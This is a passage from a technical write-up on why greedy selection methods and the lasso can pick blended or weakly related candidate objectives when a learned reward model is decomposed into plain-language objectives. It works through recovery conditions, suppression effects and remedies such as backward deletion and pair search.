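The best single candidate is not part of the best pair. A method that only adds candidates cannot remove that first choice, so after two steps at $\rho = 0.6$ it returns a pair that explains 78%, even though another pair explains 100%.

At $\rho = 0.7$, the fit shows almost no sign of the error. The blended candidate alone explains 98% of the variance, and adding a true objective improves that by only 0.04 percentage points. Any sensible stopping rule would therefore end the search after one objective, leaving a list that contains neither of the true ones.

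How much this misleads a reader depends partly on the label. "Informative and well explained" hints at both true objectives, but an LLM judge's grades for "reads as if an expert wrote it" could have the same correlations, and that label reveals neither objective. The blend also includes enthusiasm, $n$, which doesn't affect the original reward. At $\rho = 0.6$ the one-item list is $1.2g$, which equals $0.72f_1 + 0.72f_2 + 0.63n$, so a language model trained on it would be rewarded almost as much for enthusiasm as for informativeness or clarity. At $\rho = 0.7$ the weight on enthusiasm drops to 0.20, and the weights on the true objectives rise to 0.98.

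The correlation needed for this mistake falls as the number of true objectives grows. If the reward is an equal sum of $k$ uncorrelated objectives, a candidate that correlates at $\rho$ with each has an inner product of $k\rho$ with the reward. Greedy selection takes this candidate first when $\rho > 1/k$. A correlation of 0.34 is enough with three objectives, and 0.21 is enough with five.

### Why a third step repairs the list

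After the blend enters the list at $\rho=0.6$, both true objectives have an inner product of 0.28 with the residual, so which one enters next depends on chance fluctuations in the data. If $f_1$ enters next, refitting gives the blend a weight of 0.94 and $f_1$ a weight of 0.44. Informativeness then gets a total credit of 1.00 through both entries, while clarity gets only 0.56 through the blend. A reader would conclude that informativeness matters more, although the reward weights the two equally.

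The new residual is uncorrelated with $g$ and $f_1$, so $f_2$ comes third. Least squares then finds the weights that minimize the error. Weights of 1 on each true objective and 0 on the blend leave no error. As long as $\rho$ is below 0.71, the three columns are linearly independent, so no other weights do as well. The blend's weight therefore drops to exactly zero, and the user can delete the blend.

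A limit of two objectives stops the search just before this correction, so a user who knows that the reward has two objectives and sets $k=2$ gets the wrong list. Setting $k=3$ gives the right list plus an entry with no weight. It therefore helps to ask for a few more objectives than seem necessary, then remove those with weights close to zero and check that the fit holds.

Matching pursuit corrects the list much more slowly because it never refits all the weights together. It cycles through the blend and the two true objectives, multiplying the blend's weight by $2\rho^2$ every three steps. The weight falls by 28% per cycle at $\rho = 0.6$ but only 2% at $\rho = 0.7$, where the blend still has about half its original weight after a hundred steps.

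### Tropp's exact recovery condition

The threshold of $2\rho = 1$ is a special case of a general theorem. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, considered a true list of $k$ linearly independent objectives and asked when a candidate outside it can mislead orthogonal matching pursuit. Take such a candidate $g$ and find the weights $a_1,\dots,a_k$ with which the true objectives best reproduce it by least squares. The exact recovery condition is that

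$$|a_1| + |a_2| + \dots + |a_k| < 1$$

for every candidate outside the true list. If it holds, orthogonal matching pursuit finds the true list in $k$ steps, with the right weights, for every reward that is an exact weighted sum of those objectives.

The proof follows the algorithm one step at a time. Suppose every selection so far has come from the true list. The residual $r$ is the reward minus a weighted sum of true objectives, so it is itself a weighted sum of true objectives. Now split the outside candidate into the part that the true objectives reproduce and a remainder $e$ that is uncorrelated with all of them:

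$$g = a_1f_1 + \dots + a_kf_k + e .$$

The remainder contributes nothing to the inner product with $r$, which leaves

$$|\langle g, r\rangle| = \Big|\sum_j a_j\langle f_j,r\rangle\Big| \le \Big(\sum_j|a_j|\Big)\max_j|\langle f_j,r\rangle| < \max_j|\langle f_j,r\rangle| .$$

Some true objective therefore has a larger inner product with the residual than $g$ does, and the algorithm selects it. This objective must be new, because refitting leaves the residual uncorrelated with every objective already selected, so after $k$ steps the algorithm has selected every true objective.

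In the blend example the weights are $a_1 = a_2 = \rho$, so the condition is $2\rho < 1$, which matches the threshold found directly. If informativeness and clarity are correlated at $c$, the weights become $\rho/(1+c)$ and the blend is safe to have in the candidate set as long as $\rho < (1+c)/2$. At $c=0.3$ the threshold is 0.65. The correlation makes it harder for a blend to overtake the true objectives, because each one now correlates with the reward partly through the other. A blend can still overtake them, since it can correlate with each at up to 0.81.

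The same condition applies to forward stepwise regression. Herzet, Soussen and colleagues (2012) explain in *Coherence-based Partial Exact Recovery Condition for OMP/OLS* that it is sufficient for both methods to succeed, and that both can fail when it does not hold. Obj-Disco's ban on negative weights does not help either, since every weight in the blend example is positive.

### When the condition fails

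If the condition fails, some reward built from the true list defeats the algorithm at the first step. The version of this converse that Elvira and colleagues give requires only that the true objectives be linearly independent. To build the reward, choose one whose inner product with each $f_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$, matching the sign of $a_j$. Its inner product with $g$ is then $\sum_j|a_j|$, which is at least 1, so no true objective does better. (If the sum is exactly 1 there is a tie, which Tropp counts as a failure.)

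For the blend, this recipe gives $f_1+f_2$, the reward in the example. Other rewards with the same true objectives are easier for greedy selection. For $w_1f_1+w_2f_2$ with $\rho=0.6$, it makes a mistake only if the two weights have the same sign and the smaller is more than two thirds of the larger. It handles $2f_1+f_2$ correctly because informativeness has an inner product of 2 with that reward, while the blend has 1.8. If the weights are positive and the direction of $(w_1,w_2)$ is uniformly distributed, about a quarter of rewards cause a mistake at $\rho=0.6$ and about half do at $\rho=0.7$. Once one weight is more than 2.4 times the other, no candidate that correlates equally with both objectives can be selected first.

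An even blend thus poses the greatest risk of misidentification when the true objectives have equal weights. The controlled tests of Obj-Disco used an equal average of three objectives, so they were demanding in this respect, but only if the proposer suggested a blend.

### What the largest correlation guarantees

The user can't check the exact recovery condition without knowing the true list of objectives, which they are trying to find. Tropp also derived a guarantee based on coherence, which the user can compute from the candidates alone. Coherence is the largest absolute correlation $\mu$ between any two candidates.

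The weights $a_j$ satisfy the least-squares equations

$$a_j + \sum_{i\ne j}\langle f_j,f_i\rangle\,a_i = \langle f_j,g\rangle .$$

Every correlation in them is at most $\mu$ in absolute value, so $|a_j| \le \mu + \mu\sum_{i\neq j}|a_i|$. Write $A$ for the sum of all the $|a_j|$. Adding the $k$ inequalities counts each $|a_i|$ on the right $k-1$ times, which gives $A \le k\mu + (k-1)\mu A$, and hence

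$$A \le \frac{k\mu}{1-(k-1)\mu}$$

when $(k-1)\mu<1$. The right-hand side is below 1 exactly when

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

For two true objectives, greedy selection is therefore safe if every pair of candidates has a correlation below 0.33. The limit drops to 0.20 for three objectives and 0.11 for five.

The bound is sufficient but not necessary. In the blend example the coherence is $\rho$, because $f_1$ and $f_2$ are uncorrelated. At $\rho=0.4$ the coherence exceeds 1/3, so the bound does not guarantee recovery. But the exact recovery condition holds, since $2\rho=0.8<1$, and greedy selection finds the true pair whatever their weights. The same is true for every $\rho$ between 1/3 and 1/2. The bound is stricter because it applies to every candidate set with a given coherence, including those in which the two true objectives have correlation $c=-1/3$. The threshold $(1+c)/2$ for a blend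 then falls to 1/3.

No weaker limit on coherence alone could work for every reward. Four candidates $x_1, \dots, x_4$ can have pairwise correlations of $-1/3$, like arrows pointing from the centre of a tetrahedron to its corners. They sum to zero, so $x_1+x_2 = -(x_3+x_4)$. Two different pairs of candidates therefore produce the same reward, and no method could determine which pair is the true one.

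The bound is looser when the weights are unequal. *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS* (2014) proves that it approaches $1/k$ when the weights fall off steeply from largest to smallest. The bound then rises from 0.33 towards 0.50 for two objectives and from 0.20 towards 0.33 for three.

Coherence also doesn't depend on how many candidates are correlated. Suppose 100 candidates form 50 pairs, with a correlation of 0.3 within each pair and none between pairs. The coherence bound guarantees recovery only for true lists of at most two objectives. Tropp's cumulative coherence, written $\mu_1(m)$, adds up the correlations between one candidate and the $m$ others it most resembles. Greedy selection is guaranteed to recover a true list of $k$ objectives if $\mu_1(k-1)+\mu_1(k)<1$. In this example each term is at most 0.3, so the guarantee holds for a true list of any length.

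The risk comes from outside candidates that resemble a combination of true objectives, and high correlations between the true objectives themselves do not necessarily cause errors. In *Greedy Solution of Ill-Posed Problems*, Denis, Lorenz and Trede (2009) studied problems from mass spectrometry and holography in which candidates are so similar that coherence is useless. They give a small example in which three true vectors have correlations of 0.71, 0.71 and 0.50 with one another, and a fourth vector is uncorrelated with all of them. Orthogonal matching pursuit always finds the three true vectors, because the fourth is always uncorrelated with the residual.

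### Correct starts and late corrections

A correct selection makes later ones safer. Herzet and colleagues proved that with $k$ true objectives, the limit on coherence loosens to $\mu < 1/(2k-\ell-1)$ after $\ell$ correct selections. For three true objectives, the limit is 0.20 at the start, 0.25 after one correct selection and 0.33 after two.

In the blend example, only the first selection can go wrong. Once $f_1$ is on the list, the residual is proportional to $f_2$. The blend's correlation with the residual is $\rho$, which is less than 1. Its adjusted score in forward stepwise regression, $\rho/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, is also less than 1 for every possible $\rho$ below the maximum, so both methods select $f_2$. An analyst who has separate evidence for one true objective can therefore avoid the mistake by putting that objective on the list before the search begins.

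In *Polar Polytopes and Recovery of Sparse Representations*, Plumbley showed that orthogonal matching pursuit can find a true list that fails the exact recovery condition if it may take more steps than the list has entries. Herzet and colleagues credit Plumbley with first pointing out this delayed recovery, which is the kind of late correction that the third step made above.

The delay is often short in large problems. Livshits and Temlyakov, in *Sparse approximation and recovery by greedy algorithms*, proved that for random signals made of $K$ components, orthogonal matching pursuit needs at most $K(1+\epsilon)$ steps with high probability. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, a signal with 100 components takes up to 110 steps. This result is less reassuring for a reward model with two or three objectives, where a single extra step exceeds the limit. The result also assumes random signals, and a reward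 model's objectives are not chosen at random.

### Three older examples

Signal processing researchers have known about blends for decades. In the simplest case, from Elvira and colleagues, the signal is a sum of two bell curves with positive weights, and the candidate set contains a bell curve for every possible centre. Orthogonal matching pursuit always starts by selecting a curve centred somewhere between the two true curves, rather than either of them, whatever the weights and however far apart the true centres are.

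With equal weights, greedy fitting selects the exact midpoint unless the centres are more than 2.83 standard deviations apart. At that distance, the true curves have a correlation of only 0.14 with each other, and the midpoint curve has a correlation of 0.61 with each. Plain-language objectives are more like this set than a short fixed list, because a proposer can nearly always write a description that falls between two others.

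However, whether greedy fitting picks the blend depends on how similarity falls as candidates move apart. Elvira and colleagues also proved that for some one-dimensional families of candidates, orthogonal matching pursuit finds any true list of $k$ candidates in exactly $k$ steps. In one such family, similarity drops sharply as soon as two candidates differ. If two true candidates have correlation $c$, the candidate halfway between them has correlation $\sqrt{c}$ with each. Its inner product with their sum is $2\sqrt{c}$, which is always less than the $1+c$ of a true candidate.

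The second example is a signal made of two sinusoids, which Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001) tested in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*. The sinusoids' frequencies were closer together than the Rayleigh distance, the traditional limit for telling two frequencies apart. They concluded that basis pursuit, which chooses all the weights at once, can resolve such signals "in ways that MP [matching pursuit] cannot".

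Two cosines that start in phase and differ in frequency by half the Rayleigh distance are almost uncorrelated over the length of the signal, but the cosine midway between them has a correlation of $\rho = 2/\pi\approx0.64$ with each. Because $2\rho\approx1.27$ exceeds 1, a greedy method that has the midway frequency in its candidate set selects it first, even though the signal does not contain it.

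The third example shows how badly the later steps can go. In *Some remarks on greedy algorithms*, DeVore and Temlyakov (1996) started with an infinite set of uncorrelated candidates $h_1, h_2, h_3,\dots$ and added one vector $g$. Its correlation is 0.61 with both $h_1$ and $h_2$, 0.25 with $h_3$, 0.20 with $h_4$, and smaller still with each later candidate. The signal is $h_1+h_2$, so those two candidates would reproduce it perfectly.

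Matching pursuit selects $g$ first, with a weight of 1.22. This introduces small amounts of $h_3$, $h_4$ and all the rest, which the algorithm then removes one at a time. It also selects $h_1$ and $h_2$, but gives each a weight of only 0.26, and it never selects $g$ again. From the fourth step on, the error after $m$ steps is at least $1/\sqrt{m}$. If $g$ had not been added, matching pursuit would have finished in two steps.

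Orthogonal matching pursuit never selects a true objective here, even though it refits the weights. At every step after the first, the next unwanted candidate has a larger inner product with the residual than $h_1$ or $h_2$, so the algorithm selects $h_3$, $h_4$, $h_5$ and so on forever. In forward stepwise regression, the adjusted score after selecting $g$ is slightly higher for $h_1$ (0.326) than for $h_3$ (0.320), so the algorithm selects $h_1$, then $h_2$, and reaches a perfect fit in three steps.

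The two methods can therefore behave very differently after a mistake, even though the same condition determines whether they are certain to avoid one. In simulations where all candidates shared a few common components, Mukhopadhyay, Vashishtha and Chakraborty (2016), in *Signal Recovery in Uncorrelated and Correlated Dictionaries Using Orthogonal Least Squares*, found that forward stepwise regression recovered the true list far more reliably than orthogonal matching pursuit. This makes Obj-Disco's selection rule the better of the two, but its advantage depends on being able to take extra steps.

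### Noise and imperfect sums

So far the reward has been an exact sum of objectives. Any other influence on the score reduces the margin for error. Let $s$ be the largest absolute inner product between this noise and any candidate, divided by the smallest true weight. For uncorrelated true objectives, the version of the exact recovery condition that Denis and colleagues proved for noisy data becomes

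$$\sum_j|a_j| < 1-2s .$$

The factor of 2 appears because noise can raise the inner product of an outside candidate while lowering that of a true one. A blend with $\rho=0.4$ is harmless without noise, but with noise the guarantee requires $s$ to be below 0.1.

Amiraz, Krauthgamer and Nadler (2020), in *Tight Recovery Guarantees for Orthogonal Matching Pursuit Under Gaussian Noise*, worked out how large the true weights must be when the noise is random. Their requirement is proportional to

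$$\frac{\sigma}{1-(2k-1)\mu},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level, and it also grows slowly with the number of candidates. As coherence approaches the limit of $1/(2k-1)$, the denominator approaches zero. With two true objectives, a coherence of 0.2 has the same effect as multiplying the noise by 2.5, and a coherence of 0.3 multiplies it by 10.

They then showed that the requirement is close to the best possible. They constructed a candidate set and a true list whose smallest weight falls slightly below the requirement, and proved that the probability that orthogonal matching pursuit fails to find the list approaches 1 as the number of candidates grows. The coherence in this construction satisfies the noiseless bound, so the algorithm would have succeeded without noise. In simulations with 8,192 candidates and three true ones, the algorithm also usually failed on randomly generated candidate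 sets when the weights were below the threshold from the construction, so the failure does not depend on an unusual design.

More data can fix this kind of failure. For standardised objectives, the random part of each inner product is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so offsetting a tenfold increase in effective noise takes about a hundred times as many responses. But even with unlimited responses, a blend at $\rho=0.6$ has an inner product of 1.2 with the reward, compared with 1 for each true objective, so more data will not help in that case.

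These results assume that the reward is noisy but the scores on the objectives are exact. An ordinary reward model always returns the same score for the same input, so the noise represents the part of the score that the true objectives don't account for. The theorems don't cover errors in an LLM judge's grades, which change the candidates themselves.

A learned reward is also unlikely to equal any short sum. Tropp points out that a randomly chosen signal has no exact short representation at all. He therefore proved a second theorem, about the list of $k$ candidates that comes closest to the signal. If the cumulative coherence $\mu_1(k)$ is below 1/2 and every selection so far belongs to that best list, the next one will too, provided that

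$$\text{current error} > \sqrt{1+\frac{k\,(1-\mu_1(k))}{(1-2\mu_1(k))^2}}\;\times\;\text{error of the best list}.$$

For $k=2$ and $\mu_1(2)=0.2$, the square root is 2.33. If the best pair explains 90% of the variance, the guarantee applies only while the current list explains less than about 46%. Beyond that, the part of the reward that no pair can explain may influence which candidate is selected. So when the candidates for a learned reward overlap little, the first entries on a list can have some theoretical support, but later entries have less.

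### A guarantee on variance explained

Greedy methods often predict well even when their candidates are highly correlated and the recovery theorems give no guarantee. In *Submodular meets Spectral*, Das and Kempe (2011) showed why by comparing the variance explained by a greedy list with that explained by the best list of the same length.

Their answer depends on the submodularity ratio, $\gamma$. Start from some candidates already on the list and consider adding a group of up to $k$ others. Add up the improvements that each member of the group would bring by itself, and divide by the improvement that the whole group brings together. The submodularity ratio is the smallest value this fraction takes, over every such group and every starting list made of candidates that the greedy method selected. It is low when candidates are useful only in combination. For forward stepwise regression, Das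 and Kempe proved that

$$R^2_{\text{greedy}} \ge \left(1-e^{-\gamma}\right)R^2_{\text{best}},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of variance explained.

At any stage, adding all $k$ members of the best list would close the gap between the current list and the best one. Their separate improvements add up to at least $\gamma$ times the gap, so at least one member would close at least a fraction $\gamma/k$ of it. The greedy method selects the candidate with the largest improvement, so it closes at least that much. After $k$ steps, the remaining gap is at most $(1-\gamma/k)^k$ of the original, which is at most $e^{-\gamma}$. With $\gamma=1$, the greedy list explains at least 63% of what the best one does. The guarantee for orthogonal matching pursuit has the same form with a smaller exponent.

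In the blend example the ratio is lowest when the blend is already on the list, because the true objectives then improve the fit much more as a pair than they do separately. It works out as

$$\gamma = \frac{1-2\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

| | $\rho=0.6$ | $\rho=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| Submodularity ratio | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Guaranteed share of the best fit | 35% | 4% |
| Actual share with two objectives | 78% | 98% |

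The guarantee holds by a wide margin in both columns, even though the algorithm's list is wrong in both. The proof uses the best list only to show that some good candidate must be available. The proof still holds if the algorithm picks a different candidate that improves the fit at least as much, as a blend does.

Das and Kempe study prediction, which they explicitly distinguish from sparse recovery, where the aim is to find the true coefficients. In their experiments on two real data sets and one synthetic one, submodularity ratios were much higher than the candidates' near-redundancy would suggest, which helps explain why greedy methods predict so well in practice.

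## Two true objectives that offset each other

Greedy fitting picks a blended candidate over the true objectives because the blend correlates strongly with both. If the true objectives tend to offset each other, it can pick a much weaker candidate over them. Suppose a reward model gives equal weight to thoroughness and caution, but the most thorough responses tend to be the least cautious. A gain in one then usually comes with a loss in the other, so the reward changes little and each objective correlates only weakly with it, an effect statisticians call suppression.

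### Two objectives that explain 10% each

Let $f_1$ be thoroughness and $f_2$ be caution, both standardised, with a correlation of −0.8. The reward is $R=f_1+f_2$. A response one standard deviation above average in thoroughness is, on average, 0.8 standard deviations below average in caution, so its expected reward is only 0.2 above average.

The variance of the reward is $1+1-2(0.8)=0.4$, and each true objective has an inner product of 0.2 with the reward. Each alone therefore explains $0.2^2/0.4=10\%$ of the variance, although the two together always explain 100%. If the correlation between the objectives is $c$, each alone explains a share of $(1+c)/2$, which falls to 1% at $c=-0.98$.

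Now add a third candidate, good organisation, which has no weight in the reward. Well-organised responses tend to be slightly more thorough and slightly more cautious than others, with a correlation of 0.16 in each case:

$$g = 0.79f_1+0.79f_2+0.87n,$$

where $n$ is unrelated to both true objectives. Organisation has a correlation of 0.5 with the reward.

| List | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Thoroughness | 10% |
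| Caution | 10% |
| Organisation | 25% |
| Organisation and thoroughness | 31% |
| Thoroughness and caution | 100% |

Greedy selection picks organisation first, then either of the true objectives. If it picks thoroughness second, refitting gives thoroughness a weight of 0.15 and organisation a weight of 0.29. A reader of this list would conclude that organisation matters about twice as much as thoroughness, when the true weights are 0 for organisation and 1 for thoroughness.

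The threshold for a blend, $(1+c)/2$, is only 0.10 here, so a candidate that barely resembles either objective can come first.

As with blends of uncorrelated objectives, the mistake occurs only when the weights are nearly equal. If thoroughness has 14% more weight than caution, greedy selection correctly picks thoroughness before organisation. Even the most misleading candidate that correlates equally with both objectives can come first only if the larger weight is less than about 1.6 times the smaller.

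### Suppression in the regression literature

Hamilton (1987), in an article subtitled *Correlated Variables Are Not Always Redundant*, gave an extreme example in which two variables have almost no correlation with the outcome but together explain all of its variance. In a milder example from University of Notre Dame course notes, education and job experience both raise income, but people with more of one tend to have less of the other. One alone explains about 72% of the variance in income and the other about 7%, but together they explain 84.5%, which is more than the sum.

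Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, distinguish three kinds of suppression by comparing each variable's weight in a joint regression with its correlation on its own. For two standardised predictors of a standardised outcome, the joint weight of the first is

$$\beta_1=\frac{r_{y1}-r_{y2}\,r_{12}}{1-r_{12}^2},$$

where $r_{y1}$ and $r_{y2}$ are the predictors' correlations with the outcome and $r_{12}$ is their correlation with each other. For thoroughness this gives 1.58, five times its correlation of 0.32 with the reward. This is reciprocal suppression, which *Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* describes as two variables that are positively correlated with the outcome but negatively correlated with each other.

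In classical suppression, one predictor has no correlation with the outcome but still improves the fit. Nickerson and Brown give a case in which the first predictor has a correlation of 0.44 with the outcome, the second has none, and the two have a correlation of 0.60 with each other. Adding the second raises the variance explained from 19% to 30%. "Avoids padding" had the same effect in the earlier example because it was unrelated to the reward but corrected for the padding in "detail". It was not one of the true objectives, so a large joint improvement does not prove that either member of a pair is correct.

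*What makes domain knowledge difficult?* cites a literature review that found evidence of suppression in a third of publications in psychology journals. It also describes a dispute over whether such effects are real or come from unstable regressions. Instability is a reasonable worry, because a correlation of −0.8 between two predictors makes the sampling variance of each weight 2.8 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. An analyst who finds an offsetting pair should refit it on new responses. If the effect was due to chance, most of the improvement should disappear.

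### When the last gain is the largest

In the example, the three greedy steps explain an additional 25%, 6% and 69% of the variance. A rule that stops when the gain falls below 10% selects only organisation, and a rule that accepts the small second gain but stops there selects organisation and thoroughness. The error tracked by Obj-Disco's stopping rule shows the same pattern, falling by 13%, 3% and 83% of its starting value.

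A small gain is a good reason to stop only if later gains cannot be larger. A measure of fit is submodular if adding a candidate never helps more after other candidates have been added. *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) shows that the variance explained by a regression is submodular only if no variable acts as a suppressor for another, and calls that condition "rather strong". *Submodularity in Statistics* (2015) treats submodularity and the absence of suppressors as interchangeable.

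The submodularity ratio of Das and Kempe measures how far a problem departs from this ideal. Once organisation is on the list, each true objective would add 5.8% alone, but the two together would add 75%, so the ratio is 0.15. Their theorem then guarantees only 14% of the best possible fit, and greedy selection achieves 31% with two objectives. With blends, the wrong list could explain 98% of the variance. Here the fit is poor, which would alert an analyst who knows that a better one is possible. With a learned reward, 31% could also mean that no short list describes the reward well.

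Significance tests don't solve the problem either. Shieh (2004), in *Suppression Situations in Multiple Linear Regression*, shows that the usual test for adding or removing a variable is not a reliable sign of suppression. In data on homicide rates in 20 cities, population size had nearly twice the weight in a regression with poverty and unemployment that it had alone, yet it was not significant ($p=0.25$). The other two variables were significant without any suppression. Twenty cities are too few to show that population truly mattered, but the example does show that the test doesn't measure suppression.

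A better stopping rule compares the remaining correlations with those expected by chance. Thoroughness has a correlation of 0.27 with the residual after organisation enters, and caution has a correlation of 0.53 after thoroughness enters. With 1,000 responses and 50 unrelated candidates, the largest chance correlation would rarely exceed 0.1, so the search would continue through both steps. For a learned reward, this rule may produce a long list, because many small influences can be detected in a large sample. The analyst then has to remove objectives as well as add them.

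### Least angle and forward stagewise regression

Efron and colleagues compared forward selection, which they call "overly greedy", with three methods that take smaller steps. They used 64 predictors built from the diabetes data, including squares and interactions, and 100 simulated outcomes. Forward selection recovered 95.0% of the true signal after three steps, then got worse quickly as it added more predictors. The other three methods peaked at about 96.3% after ten steps, then declined slowly.

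Least angle regression, one of these methods, starts with the same predictor as forward selection but increases its weight only until a second predictor is equally correlated with the residual. It then changes both weights so that the two correlations stay equal as they fall, until a third predictor's correlation matches theirs, and so on. Lu says the method ends at the full least-squares solution once all the variables are included. With ten predictors, it took only ten steps.

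In the thoroughness-and-caution example, least angle regression still selects organisation first. Forward selection would give organisation a weight of 0.32, but least angle regression stops increasing it at 0.14, when both true objectives are as strongly correlated with the residual as organisation is. The weights on thoroughness and caution then rise to 1 while organisation's falls to 0. These final weights are exactly right, but organisation remains on the list of selected objectives until the end.

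Forward stagewise regression leaves organisation's weight at 0.14 until the true weights reach 0.69. By then organisation is negatively correlated with the residual, so further small steps reduce its weight to zero. Smaller steps limit the damage from the wrong first choice but don't prevent that choice, because neither true objective looks important at the start. A user who stops either method early gets a list containing only organisation.

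### Why the lasso admits the wrong candidate first

The lasso considers all the weights together. With inner products defined as averages, it chooses the weights that minimise

$$\tfrac12\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j|w_j| .$$

The penalty $\lambda$ controls how many weights are nonzero. A large enough penalty sets them all to zero, and lowering it adds candidates to the list.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Thoroughness | Caution | Organisation |
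|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first weight to become nonzero always belongs to the candidate with the largest inner product with the reward, which greedy selection would also choose. Here that is organisation, at 0.32 against 0.20 for the true objectives. Increasing both true weights together would improve the fit much more, but the penalty applies to each weight, and starting from zero, a small amount of weight reduces the error fastest when it goes to organisation.

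No positive penalty gives a list with only thoroughness and caution. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when this happens. As in the exact recovery condition, let $a_1,\dots,a_k$ be the weights with which the true objectives best reproduce an outside candidate, and let $s_j$ be the sign of true objective $j$'s weight in the reward. The irrepresentable condition requires

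$$|a_1s_1+\dots+a_ks_k|<1$$

for every candidate outside the true list. Zhao and Yu proved that, apart from a technical boundary case, the lasso can reliably find the true list from large samples if and only if this condition holds. If it fails, no amount of data and no choice of penalty will fix the problem.

For organisation the sum is $0.79+0.79=1.58$, so the irrepresentable condition fails. If the reward were thoroughness minus caution, the sum would be zero and the condition would hold for organisation. The exact recovery condition adds the absolute values, so it gives 1.58 for both rewards. It is equivalent to requiring the irrepresentable condition for every pattern of signs.

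Greedy selection and the lasso can still disagree on a particular reward, such as $3f_1+f_2$. The signs are the same as before, so the lasso still cannot isolate the pair, and it adds organisation before caution. Orthogonal matching pursuit selects thoroughness first. Caution then has a larger inner product with the residual than organisation does (0.36 to 0.28), so the method finds the true pair in two steps. Forward stepwise regression also finds it in two steps, with a wider margin at the second (0.60 to 0.29).

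*On the Consistency of Feature Selection using Greedy Least Squares Regression* (Zhang, 2009) extends Tropp's result for orthogonal matching pursuit to noisy data. The algorithm finds exactly the true objectives with high probability if the exact recovery condition holds, every true weight is large enough compared with the noise, and the stopping threshold is set just above the noise. In the worst case, the lasso needs weights about $\sqrt{k}$ times as large, where $k$ is the number of true objectives. If the exact recovery condition fails, there are rewards with arbitrarily large weights for which the first selection is wrong more than half the time, however many responses the analyst collects.

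Zhang notes that the lasso's weights can converge to the true values even when it selects the wrong set of objectives. In the last rows of the table, organisation is still present at a penalty of 0.01, but its weight is less than a hundredth of the others. Deleting tiny weights and refitting would recover the pair, but the analyst must then choose a cutoff, which is harder when the reward may contain real objectives with small weights.

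### Requiring an exact fit

Among all the sets of weights that reproduce the reward exactly, basis pursuit chooses the one with the smallest total absolute value. In this example only one set fits exactly, so basis pursuit returns thoroughness and caution with the right weights. The lasso's solution approaches this one as its penalty approaches zero.

The exact fit makes recovery possible even though the irrepresentable condition fails. Plumbley proved that a weaker condition, due to Fuchs, is necessary and sufficient for recovery by basis pursuit. It requires a vector whose inner product with each true objective equals the sign of that objective's weight, and whose inner product with every other candidate is between −1 and 1. Under the irrepresentable condition, this vector must be a weighted sum of the true objectives, but Fuchs's condition also lets it include $n$, the part of organisation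 unrelated to the reward. For example, $5(f_1+f_2)-1.5n$ has an inner product of 1 with each true objective and 0.28 with organisation.

Adding another candidate can remove this advantage. Let $h=0.79(f_1+f_2)-0.87n$, which resembles the true objectives as much as organisation does, but whose unrelated part has the opposite sign. Then $0.63(g+h)$ also reproduces the reward exactly. Basis pursuit minimises the total size of the weights, so it selects this false pair, whose weights total 1.26, over the true pair, whose weights total 2. The case is contrived, but it shows that basis pursuit can fail when the true objectives offset each other, because they then need large weights.

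A learned reward also rarely has an exact fit, because with thousands of responses and a few dozen candidate objectives, there are usually no weights that reproduce every score. Allowing some error turns the problem back into the lasso, where the first objective to enter is a false one.

### Deleting candidates and searching pairs

Forward selection cannot undo a choice. Zhang (2008), in *Adaptive Forward-Backward Greedy Algorithm for Sparse Learning with Linear Models*, addressed this with an algorithm called FoBa. After adding a candidate and refitting, FoBa finds the candidate whose removal would increase the error least, and deletes it if the increase is no more than half the reduction in error from the corresponding forward step. This limit prevents deletions from cancelling all the progress of the forward steps.

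In the example, FoBa adds organisation, thoroughness and caution in turn. After the third step, organisation has a weight of zero, so FoBa deletes it without worsening the fit and returns the true pair. However, FoBa stops when a forward step improves the fit by less than a set threshold. If that threshold is above 5.8% of the reward's variance, FoBa stops with only organisation on the list. Zhang recommends using a small threshold and choosing the stopping point by cross-validation.

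Zhang also proved that FoBa finds the true list with high probability under conditions where forward selection can make mistakes. The true weights must be large enough compared with the noise, and small groups of candidates must not be nearly redundant. The theorem's constants are very conservative. In this example, it requires a stopping threshold below 2% of the reward's variance. If noise adds a tenth of the reward's variance, an 85% guarantee also requires about 78,000 responses. A thousand would normally be enough here, because the differences between the candidates are much larger than the sampling error.

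Simulations support the use of deletion. Zhang generated 50 data sets, each with 100 observations and 500 moderately correlated candidates, five of them true. When each method selected five candidates, FoBa chose 0.76 wrong ones on average, forward selection 1.8 and the lasso 3.2. On Boston house-price data, FoBa also predicted better when it selected few candidates, but its test error rose faster as it selected more, because a more thorough search can fit more of the noise.

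Backward elimination starts with every candidate and repeatedly removes the least useful one. It succeeds immediately in the example because the full regression gives organisation a weight of zero. Hamilton recommended it over forward selection for this kind of problem. Shieh questions that advice because backward elimination uses the same significance test, and Zhang points out that it fails when there are more candidates than observations. The full regression can then fit the data perfectly, and so can the regression left after removing any one candidate. A reward analysis with dozens of candidates and thousands of responses doesn't have that problem, but all the candidates must exist before elimination starts.

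Searching all pairs is the most direct fix when the analyst suspects two offsetting objectives. Thoroughness and caution together explain 100%, and every other pair explains 31%. The 54 candidates from three rounds of Obj-Disco would make only 1,431 pairs. If candidate $h$ is also present, the search finds two perfect pairs. The analyst can at least see from the tie that the answer is uncertain, whereas basis pursuit returns a single wrong answer.

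### What non-negative weights change

Obj-Disco allows only non-negative weights, but in the main example this constraint does not prevent greedy selection's first mistake or change any of the gains, because no fit along the way has a negative weight. Organisation has a weight of 0.32 at first, 0.29 after thoroughness is added, and zero after caution is added.

Requiring non-negative weights can exclude some false objectives. In another of Nickerson and Brown's cases, two predictors have correlations of 0.44 and 0.10 with the outcome and 0.60 with each other. Ordinary regression gives the second a weight of −0.26 despite its positive correlation with the outcome, while non-negative regression gives it a weight of zero. For the lasso with non-negative weights, the irrepresentable condition becomes one-sided, so a candidate is harmless if $a_1+\dots+a_k$ is below 1, even if it is far below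 −1. This protection can fail if the proposer names the opposite quality, such as "avoids padding" instead of "padding".

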